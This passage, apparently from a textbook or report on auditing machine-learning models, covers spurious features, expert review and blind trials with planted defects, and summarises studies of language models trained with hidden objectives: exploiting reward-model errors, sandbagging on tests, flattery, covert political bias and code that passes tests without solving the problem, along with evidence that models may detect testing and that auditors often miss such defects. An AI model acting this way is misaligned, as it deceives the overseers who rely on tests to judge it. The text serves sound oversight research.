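Even an edit that removes only the spurious feature can make a model worse. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this in a setting where the spurious feature adds no information beyond the proper features.

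To put their smallest example in terms of skin lesions, suppose that a lesion's true risk score is 2d + 2r, where d is its darkness and r its irregularity, and that staff take s = d + αr photographs of it. The training sample contains only one lesion, with d = 1 and r = 0, so s = 1 and the score is 2.

Without s, the model learns the rule 2d. With s, it can also fit the lesion with the rule d + s. Training tends to find the solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum, which is 1² + 1² = 2 for d + s and 2² = 4 for 2d. Since s = d + αr, the rule d + s equals 2d + αr.

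The sample contains no information about irregularity. On a new lesion, the model without s, the number of photographs, is wrong by 2r, and the model with s is wrong by (2 − α)r. If staff photograph irregular lesions more often, with α = 2, the model with s is exactly right, and removing s makes it worse. If α = −1, its error is 3r, and removing s helps. An auditor has to know why staff take extra photographs to tell which case applies.

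Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can raise or lower the error, depending on how the other features vary, even when the data are balanced so that the spurious feature is independent of the answer in both training and test data.

Their experiments with real photographs show that the effects can be uneven. A network had to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

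| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings | Accuracy without earrings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing earrings lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point on the held-out test, where earrings and lipstick usually go together. If the four groups were equally common and the accuracy within each stayed the same, the same edit would raise the network's accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. Auditors therefore need the written claim about the target population to decide whether to make the edit.

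Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose three clues always agree in the training data, and the model has to reach a score of 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives each clue a weight of 2/3. If an expert deletes one clue and the developers retrain the model, the other two get a weight of 1 each. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from the lipstick model, it became slightly more sensitive to earrings. An auditor who deletes a hospital tag should therefore check again whether the model relies on the scanner type or the department.

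Extra unlabelled data can reduce the accuracy lost by removing a spurious feature. Khani and Liang used the full model to label 50,000 photographs, then trained a new model without the earrings feature on those labels and the original ones. Its accuracy was 83.2%, close to the full model's 83.5%, and changing the recorded value for earrings could not affect its answers. In another of their experiments, the gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training sample grew, so the loss may be smaller for models trained on large datasets.

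### Improving a model and certifying one

The experiments with rules and sparse features show that people's judgments can make a model more accurate on changed data. An audit also has to decide whether a model is fit for use as it stands. An expert can improve a model by removing more harmful parts than useful ones, but to certify it they must not have missed anything that would cause an unacceptable loss.

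The edited profession classifier suggests how much a careful reviewer can miss. Every feature that remained among the 67 had passed the review, yet before further training the classifier was still eight percentage points less accurate on atypical people than on typical ones. The classifier trained on balanced data had no such gap. The review had removed most of the reliance on gender but apparently not all of it.

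Digitale and colleagues compared the experts' ratings with the rules, found no major problems in their data, and took this as a reason to trust the model. With the three most disputed rules deleted, the model's AUC was still 0.016 lower in the other unit than in the first. This loss may be acceptable, but nobody had asked the experts to predict it.

None of these studies measured a false alarm rate either. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the 67 features in a classifier they knew to be defective, but a reader might also reject many features in a sound one. They could have compared it with their classifier trained on balanced data. Reviewers who did not know which classifier was which could have read the features of both and said which one they would trust to classify female professors and male nurses.

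## Auditing language models for behaviour their tests did not show

Researchers have run blind reviews of this kind on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. A general-purpose language model is harder to audit than a mole classifier, and the first difficulty is writing down the claim.

### What changes with a general-purpose model

The auditors of a mole classifier can specify its target population. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a general model has no fixed set of tasks. The same model may summarise a doctor's notes in one office and help write software in another, and many of its uses have no standard test. People decide what to ask it, partly by what they think it does well. If t(x, f(x)) is 1 when model f answers question x correctly and 0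 when it doesn't, the model's accuracy in use is

Σ_x h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of people's questions to model f that are question x. An ordinary test uses the same shares for every model. Here they depend on the model, so a better model can have a harder target population.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second is good at all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will be right 67% of the time, though it is more capable than the first model, which will be right 100% of the time on arithmetic alone.

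The training sample is also too large to read. Meta trained Llama 3.3, which several of the experiments below use, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One person would need tens of thousands of years to read that much text, so auditors can only search it or sample from it.

Auditors have to consider a model's conduct as well as its accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes, in which a system causes harm without knowing it will, from misalignment, in which it knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. An AI agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake. A system that gives confident answers it "knows" to be wrong, and that people fail to catch, is misaligned. (The paper uses "know" broadly, to include biases a model has learned as something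 like an instinct.) A language model could answer every test question correctly and still treat some users badly in situations the tests left out.

### The hidden-objective experiment

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as people would. Reward models make systematic errors, and an assistant can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about a number of these errors and trained it to exploit some of them. In later tests, the model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded. It had acquired the general objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

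This matters for an audit because each exploited error looks like a separate quirk. If an auditor found three quirks and had the developers correct them, the objective that produced those quirks would remain, and it could produce others in cases nobody had tested.

Four teams who knew neither the objective nor the training had up to three days to investigate the model. Three could examine its parameters and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which later built on this work, reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. These were the three with full access, and their methods included reading sparse features, finding prompts that drew out revealing replies, and searching the training data.

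The team without the training data failed, although Liu and colleagues had thought such limited access was mostly enough for auditing medical models. This team also lacked the model's parameters, and it was only one team, so we can't tell from the experiment which kind of access made the difference. The training data were also unusually helpful, because they included documents describing the reward models' errors. A company's real training data might contain nothing that describes a fault so plainly.

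### A blind audit that included sound models

All four teams investigated the same defective model, so the experiment could not show how often auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities by scoring lower on a test than it could. This would undermine even a well-designed test, since a developer who saw a low score might release a model with dangerous abilities.

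One group, working with the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test. The other three were sound but had harmless oddities, such as frequent use of double negatives. A separate team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging. They could compare the models with a weaker one they knew was sound.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's activations. They caught one of the two defective models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound ones, so they classified only one of the five correctly. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This helped them find the defective model they had missed, but they still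 classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

The false alarms came mostly from the harmless oddities, which made sound models look suspicious in transcripts and set off the probes. Further training was more informative. Training a defective model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But some sound models also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. This matters less to a developer who only wants a valid test score, because the training removes sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it.

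The group that prepared the models was trying to fool the auditors, so defects that arise by accident might be easier to find. In an earlier trial with simpler models, auditors who spent 40 person-hours reading and prompting mostly succeeded, although they again missed one of two defective models. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models are too few to estimate detection rates. Still, the result shows that people who look hard for a defect can find signs of one in a sound model.

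### AuditBench and its AI auditors

Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat, because experts are scarce and can't audit a model blind once they know what is wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used AI agents as auditors. Their benchmark has 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing programs that pass the given tests without solving the problem. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 with each behaviour, making 56 models, none of which readily reveals its behaviour.

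The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under audit and, in most conditions, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. These were some of the success rates:

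| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of conversations run by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Replies after shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| One of three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

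The unusual ways of prompting were supplying the first words of the model's reply, having it write the user's next message, and having it continue plain text outside a conversation. None of these helped until a second model thought up the prompts. Tools that read a model's internal activations helped with some models, but did worse than the best prompting tools.

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator who uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

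One problem was that the agents made little use of their tools. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the first words of a reply, they often picked words that the model would probably have used anyway.

Some tools also distracted the agents. When the team shifted a model's activations towards honesty, the model often reported faults it did not have, and the agents spent their time on these. Agents with Petri's transcripts tested the model themselves about a third as often as agents without them. The agents with transcripts found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but they found a bias about animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone.

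Agents also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For the model that wrote programs to pass the given tests, sparse features pointed to the formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked it general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

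The sparse features did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Agents with chat alone found the scepticism in one of 16 investigations of one version of the model, and agents with sparse features found it in eight. The agents picked out a topic from the features, then asked ordinary questions about it.

The agents' success depended heavily on how the team had trained a behaviour into the model. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest kind of model and 22.2% of the hardest. On the hardest kind, agents did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and the best tool improved their success rate by only 2.1 percentage points. An auditing tool that works on one set of prepared models may therefore fail on others.

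These rates describe a small AI agent, and a human expert might use the tools better or be misled in other ways. The benchmark has no sound models, and an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often such an agent would call a sound model flawed.

### Audits of models that companies have released

AI agents already do part of the work in real audits. In 2025, Anthropic assessed released models from OpenAI alongside its own. For the most labour-intensive part, it used an automated agent to test the models in many simulated situations. Anthropic concluded that no model was egregiously misaligned, but it found concerning behaviour from every model in the simulations. It was further reassured somewhat because the models had been in public use for some time. An auditor of an unreleased model doesn't have that evidence.

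A post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that such assessments are less reliable than developers' reports suggest. Models can probably often detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. The tests may also fail to draw out everything a model can do, and a model might deliberately underperform without anyone noticing. The post adds that combining tests gives little extra assurance because many of them share these weaknesses.

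*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of leading AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should still work if somebody tries to deceive the auditors. The three-day and 240-hour exercises above would be closest to the lowest level, so a favourable verdict from one of them should not count as assurance at the highest level.

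### How people extrapolate from a few answers

An auditor who chats with a model sees a few dozen answers and has to judge millions of others from them. Vafa and colleagues measured how people make this kind of judgment, using 16,347 questions from 79 sets of test tasks ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw the model's answer to another question and could revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 such responses.

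For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, but the changes they did make were predictable. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, predicted whether an estimate would change with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. BERT's average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people react more to errors.

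Vafa and colleagues then tested whether these expectations matched what eight real models could do. If b is the person's estimate and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the person's score on a question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The team rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers, as a more cautious user would. With α = 1, the user relies on the model for any question it seems more than 50% likely to get right, and with α = 99 the threshold is 99%.

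| Model | User who requires 50% | User who requires 90% | User who requires 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

People's expectations matched GPT-4's performance best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. This is probably because users often see a weak model make mistakes, which warns them that it may fail again. They see a stronger model fail less often, so they expect it to succeed on questions it will get wrong. Llama-2, for example, solved a puzzle about players swapping positions in a football match and then failed a nearly identical one. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong.

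The differences in the last column are small, however. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that the model got wrong, and it implies that people gave every model a little over a 60% chance of answering these questions correctly. The main problem was that people were overconfident about all eight models, and they were only slightly more overconfident about GPT-4. The estimates b also came from BERT, not directly from people, and each was based on a single earlier answer. The models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues think people's expectations will change as people learn more about what models can do.

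The participants were not subject experts. An expert knows better which questions people find hard, but this knowledge could mislead them about a model. They might assume that a model that can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, because this is nearly always true of people. An auditor should therefore also test easy questions that a human specialist would never get wrong.

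Newer models may be more predictable, at least for a statistical method. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred a model's beliefs from some of its responses and used them to predict its other choices, for instance predicting its decisions from its probability estimates. The predictions ranked the choices of highly capable models well, with concordance indices between 0.8 and 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but were much less accurate for weaker models. This does not contradict the survey, which concerned correct answers, because a model can be consistently wrong.

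Auditors might also ask the model what it can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

### Whether a model's explanations help to predict it

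A language model can also explain its answers in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

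gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5/20, or 25%.

The team tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. The gains were largest for predictions of diabetes (43% on average) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%).

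The observers in this study were five other language models, not people. Most of the benefit did not depend on any special knowledge the model had of itself, since a sensible account of why anyone might give the same answer was nearly as useful. When the team replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%.

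Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted the model's choice wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. An ethicist who read only the first explanation could have approved a principle that the model did not follow.

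The paired cases differed in at most two features, so the experiment tested predictions about very similar inputs. Auditors usually need to predict behaviour on inputs that differ more. Mayne and colleagues also stress that their measure is an average, which may not give enough assurance when a single failure would be serious.

The evidence from people is weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw the model's explanations. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

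The explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question, but not when the alteration changed a condition they had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction. An auditor can guard against false confidence by writing down predictions for new inputs, running the model on those inputs and counting the wrong predictions before giving a verdict.

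### Automated searches for shortcuts in text

For text classifiers, researchers have automated much of the search for shortcuts. *UNMASK* was tested mainly on classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Such classifiers often rely on superficial patterns. For example, they may predict a contradiction because the second sentence contains "never". The search has four steps:

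1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The software runs this code on the labelled examples and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier relies on each pattern, using the comparison of prediction rates described earlier.
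4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a second one checks the rewriting. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

The last two steps ruled out some of the patterns. Of ten that passed the second step, the older classifier BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six. One pattern was very strongly associated with a label (an odds ratio of 10), but neither model used it as a shortcut.

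Researchers could then use the confirmed patterns to retrain BERT. The best method raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test designed so that one common shortcut fails, although results varied between training runs. This is some evidence that the patterns mattered beyond the original data.

Despite the automation, someone still has to check that the rewritten texts keep their meaning; in a review of 100, 94 did. The rewriting may also change more than one thing, especially when the software removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect can exaggerate each pattern's importance. The method can find only patterns that can be expressed in a short piece of code, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style.

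People also have to decide whether a pattern is spurious. When the researchers applied the method to a classifier of toxic online comments, six of the ten patterns contained words for religious, ethnic or other groups of people. A classifier that treats a comment as toxic because it mentions such a group is probably making a mistake. But another of the ten was derogatory language, which is part of what makes a comment toxic. The software confirmed that the classifier used both kinds of pattern, but a moderator who knows the forum would have to decide which to remove.

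## Working out how much a clean audit is worth

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model is sound or the auditors missed a defect. To judge which is more likely, an organisation needs to know how often its auditors miss defects and how often they object to sound models. It can measure both by testing the auditors on models whose defects, if any, it already knows.

### What passing an audit implies

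Let p be the share of defective models among those that come up for audit, s the audit's sensitivity and a its false alarm rate. Defective models that pass make up a share p(1 − s) of all models, and sound models that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − a). The probability that a passed model is defective is therefore

p(1 − s) / [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a) ]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are defective and auditors flag 20% of the sound ones. Then 560 of the 700 sound models pass.

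| Sensitivity | Defective models that pass | Chance that a passed model is defective | Chance that a flagged model is defective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 30 | 5% | 66% |
| 50% | 150 | 21% | 52% |
| 10% | 270 | 33% | 18% |

Before the audit, each model had a 30% chance of being defective. If the auditors find half of the defective models, that chance falls to 21% for the models they pass, which is a small improvement for several days of specialists' work. In the last row, a pass slightly raises the chance that a model is defective, because the auditors pass 90% of defective models but only 80% of sound ones. A pass lowers that chance only if s is greater than a, which it was not in the first phase of the sandbagging audit.

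The value of p has to come from outside the audit, for instance from how often similar models have failed at new hospitals. With s = 0.5 and a = 0.2, a model that passes has a 3% chance of being defective if p is 5%, and a 48% chance if p is 60%. Two people who agree about how good the auditors are can therefore still disagree about a model that passed, because they assume different values of p.

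### A trial with planted defects

To measure s and a, organisers give auditors a mixture of sound and defective models without saying which is which. They first need to define "defective" based on the written claim. In the earlier example, the claim allowed a loss of five percentage points. A model that relies on the paper tag in 10% of photographs loses 4.5 points at the second clinic, so it counts as sound even though it uses the tag. A model that relies on the tag in 30% of photographs loses 13.5 points and is defective. Including models with several levels of reliance on the tag, not just the extremes that Adebayo and colleagues tested, would show how large a defect must be before auditors notice it.

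The organisers also have to confirm that each planted defect exists, or they will blame auditors for missing something that isn't there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the models published with AuditBench. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did, as the paper required.

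A single model can sometimes be used for both the test cases and the controls. *CleanScore* (2026) describes tests for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. The researchers deliberately trained a model on 100 of the questions under audit and kept another 100 out of its training for comparison. Organisers of an image trial could similarly add a tag to the images for one diagnosis and leave the rest untagged.

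Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, carried out a full trial with models that predict death or disability after a stroke. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, but the same design would work with physicians:

1. Train eight sound models on records from a large stroke trial.
2. Make three defective copies of each, 24 in all, by adding one flaw to each copy's output.
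3. Give the 32 models random names and fix the key before the audits begin.
4. Decide in advance which reports will count as finding a flaw.
5. Have the auditor query each model and list its problems in a form that a program can check. Repeat this in three separate sessions.
6. Compare the reports with the key, and check every other reported problem on the model.

Some flaws made the model underestimate the risk for a subgroup, so that a patient with a predicted risk of 30% would appear to have one of 14%. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as drowsiness, or made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

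Before the first audit, Liu and Yang found that the software's error messages exposed the part of the program that added the flaw. This could have broken the blinding, so they closed the leak. They also replaced one planted reversal after finding that the factor had almost no effect in the sound model, so reversing it would have changed little.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest planted reversal. But the auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 sessions on sound models. It listed an average of 17.3 problems for a sound model and 10.0 for a defective one, so judging the models by the number of problems reported would have made the defective ones look better.

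Many of these complaints were accurate. The sound models had learned from real patients, and some had small steps in their predictions that a reviewer could reasonably mention. The auditor did not have to give an overall verdict, so its false alarm rate depends on how somebody turns its list of complaints into a verdict. Here are two possible rules, again with p = 30%.

| Flag the model if | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Passed model is defective | Flagged model is defective |
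| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor reports any problem | At least 96% | 88% | At most 12.5% | About 32% |
| The first problem listed passes the program's check | At least 94% | 25% | At most 3% | About 62% |

Under the first rule, a flag raises the chance of a defect only from 30% to 32%, so it is almost worthless. The second rule works much better with the same reports, but Liu and Yang did not set it in advance, so it would need a new trial. The false alarm rates also come from only eight sound models.

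Auditors' reasons matter as well as their verdicts. If a dermatologist rejects a classifier because of how it treats hair, but its planted defect is a tag, the rejection is correct only by luck. Organisers should count it as a flag but not as a discovery of the tag. They can also ask auditors for a probability instead of a yes or no, to see how detections and false alarms change with the threshold for flagging.

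*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports this trade-off for an automatic detector that flags individual predictions driven by a planted shortcut. At one threshold, the detector caught every shortcut in the images and 73.8% of those in text, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but raised the false alarm rate to 4.4% on one dataset and 6.7% on the other.

### How many planted defects a trial needs

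If a panel's true miss rate is m, the chance that it finds all 20 defects in a trial is (1 − m)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when m is 13.9%, so a panel that finds all 20 could still have a miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n successes and no misses, which gives 15% here.

With p = 0.3 and a = 0.2, a miss rate of 14% means that 7% of passed models are defective. To show that the miss rate is below 10%, the panel would have to find 29 planted defects without a miss, or 59 to show that it is below 5%.

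Repeating an audit does not always add evidence. If each of n/k models goes through k audits and ρ is the correlation between results for the same model, the n audits are worth only

n / [ 1 + (k − 1)ρ ]

independent ones. In Liu and Yang's trial, the three sessions on each defective model always agreed about the planted flaw, so ρ was 1 and the 72 sessions were worth 72/3 = 24. Their 95% interval for the sensitivity accordingly runs from 80% to 99%.

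The uncertainty is even greater for individual types of flaw. The limits below come from the exact calculation because the rule of three applies only when there are no misses.

| Planted flaw | Models in which the auditor found it | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk too low for a subgroup | 8 of 8 | Up to 31% |
| Reversed risk factor | 7 of 8 | Up to 47% |
| Arbitrary jump in risk | 8 of 8 | Up to 31% |

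An overall sensitivity can mislead if the mix of defects in the trial differs from the mix in practice. If a panel finds 90% of planted tags and 20% of planted blurs, its sensitivity in a trial with equal numbers of each is 55%. But if four out of five defects in real classifiers resemble the blur, its sensitivity in practice is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%, and the chance that a passed model is defective rises from 19% to 26%. A trial that planted only tags would not measure how well the panel finds blurs, even if the panel found every tag.

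### Arranging the panel

If three experts work independently and each finds half of the defects, all three will miss only 0.5³ = 12.5% of them. But their false alarms also add up if one objection is enough to flag a model. The table assumes that each expert wrongly objects to 20% of sound models.

| | One expert | Three experts, one objection is enough | Three experts, two must object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
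| Sensitivity | 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 49% | 10% |
| Chance that a passed model is defective | 21% | 9% | 19% |

A hospital that worries more about using a bad model than about missing a good one might run further tests after a single objection and reject the model only after two.

Real panels will usually do worse than this, because experts tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half of the defects are easy, and each expert finds 90% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. Each expert still finds half of all defects, but the three together miss 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 36.5%. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that individual reviewers missed 74% of the planted flaws they encountered. Panels of three to six reviewers together missed 16 of 33, about twice as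 many as they would have if the reviewers' misses were independent.

It helps to choose experts who are likely to overlook different things. For a mole classifier, a dermatologist knows what melanoma looks like, a medical photographer may notice the lighting, and a nurse may know when staff attach tags. These experts will disagree more often, as the students did when they described slices of a model's errors, but the panel will consider more possibilities. When experts agree, they may all be correct or they may share a blind spot. Organisers can find out which by including defects they already know about.

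Experts should write down their suspicions before they see an explanation or anyone else's findings, because either could sway them, as wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar effect when AI agents audited whole models. Half of the agents that read another program's summaries used their own questions to test ideas from those summaries. One idea was that the model wanted to preserve itself. This was not one of the planted behaviours, and agents without the summaries almost never raised it. If human experts give one verdict before seeing explanations and another afterwards, a trial can also measure whether the explanations help.

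Experts who expect a model to be good may look harder for reasons to approve it. Organisers can reduce this confirmation bias by hiding the developer's name, the held-out score and the other experts' verdicts. They should also hide how many of the models are defective. Three quarters of Liu and Yang's models were defective, and someone who knew that would probably flag models more readily than in ordinary work.

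A checklist makes reports easy to compare, but it also gives auditors hints about what to look for. In their instructions, Liu and Yang named the three kinds of problem they had planted, so their results do not show what the auditor would have found without that hint. Warnings can also make people suspicious of sound models, as happened with participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study who saw concept scores. Auditors could first describe any problems in their own words, then work through a checklist of known cues. Organisers would score the two parts separately, because only the first part shows whether experts notice defects that nobody has suggested to them.

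Independence from the developer matters for more than financial reasons, because people who helped build a model are likely to share the assumptions that let a defect through. The coal-mine researchers reduced this risk by recruiting new reviewers. Organisers could measure the effect by giving the same models to the developer's experts and to outsiders. The people who plant the defects should not decide whether a vague report counts as a discovery. Liu and Yang left that decision to a program. For free-text reports, organisers could use a judge who does not know who wrote them.

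### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

Even with these precautions, a sceptic can object that planted defects are easier to find than natural ones, or just different. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives this objection some support. It examined 33 language models that researchers had trained further on a narrow topic, such as false facts about baking cakes. The extra training left traces in how the models processed even the first few words of unrelated text. An AI agent that could read these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

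*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that simply asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs was an effective way to uncover a planted fact, because of quirks in the training documents. The paper recommends that researchers avoid describing planted facts as surprising in those documents.

Defects can be harder to find when they are planted more realistically. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They tried to make each habit appear about equally often whatever the method, but tools that read the models' activations detected the habits much better in some versions than in others. Detection was often worst when the researchers had worked the habit into part of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural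 defect arises.

One remedy is to mix unrelated material into the extra training. This mostly removed the traces that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes, but it can leave other traces. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in a language model that answers medical questions, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. After they mixed in ordinary conversations, 11.1% of the model's written reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

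Wang and colleagues therefore propose three checks. The planted behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise, the model should keep its general abilities, and its outputs should look natural. Scaling back the planted change can help. In one model with a bias about patients' age, reducing the change to 80% of full strength left the bias about as frequent and restored some of the medical accuracy the model had lost.

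Wang and colleagues' results suggest that planting defects artificially can bias a trial in either direction, although the evidence is only correlational. A tool that reads activations recovered more about a racial bias from models with better medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias from models with better conversational ability. We therefore can't treat a trial's result as an upper limit on the auditors' sensitivity, as we could if artificial defects were always easier to find.

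The objection is weaker when organisers plant a tag in a classifier's training images, because the model then learns to use the tag through ordinary training, just as it would learn to use a real hospital's tag. Liu and Yang added large changes to the output of finished models, so their flaws were more artificial. Even a tag can be unrealistically neat if it has the same size and position in every image of one class. Organisers can move it around, leave it off some images and put it on a few of the wrong ones, as forgetful staff would.

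They can also include natural defects by using models that have already failed elsewhere for a known reason, provided the experts don't recognise the models. Few such models may be available, but even a handful can show whether the planted defects are a fair test. If a panel finds 18 of 20 planted defects but only one of five natural ones, it would be rash to use 90% as the sensitivity in the formula. With a sensitivity of 20%, equal to the false alarm rate assumed above, a pass would leave the chance of a defect at 30%, the same as before the audit.

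## Testing the expert's verdict on data from elsewhere

A trial with planted defects measures how often auditors are right in general. To find out whether they are right about a particular model, an organisation can ask them to predict how the model will perform at a new site, then test it there.

### Writing down the forecast

A forecast, like the claim, must be specific enough for later results to contradict it. Before anyone sees results from the new site, the experts should write down which differences they expect there, how each will affect the model's output, and how much accuracy the model will lose in total.

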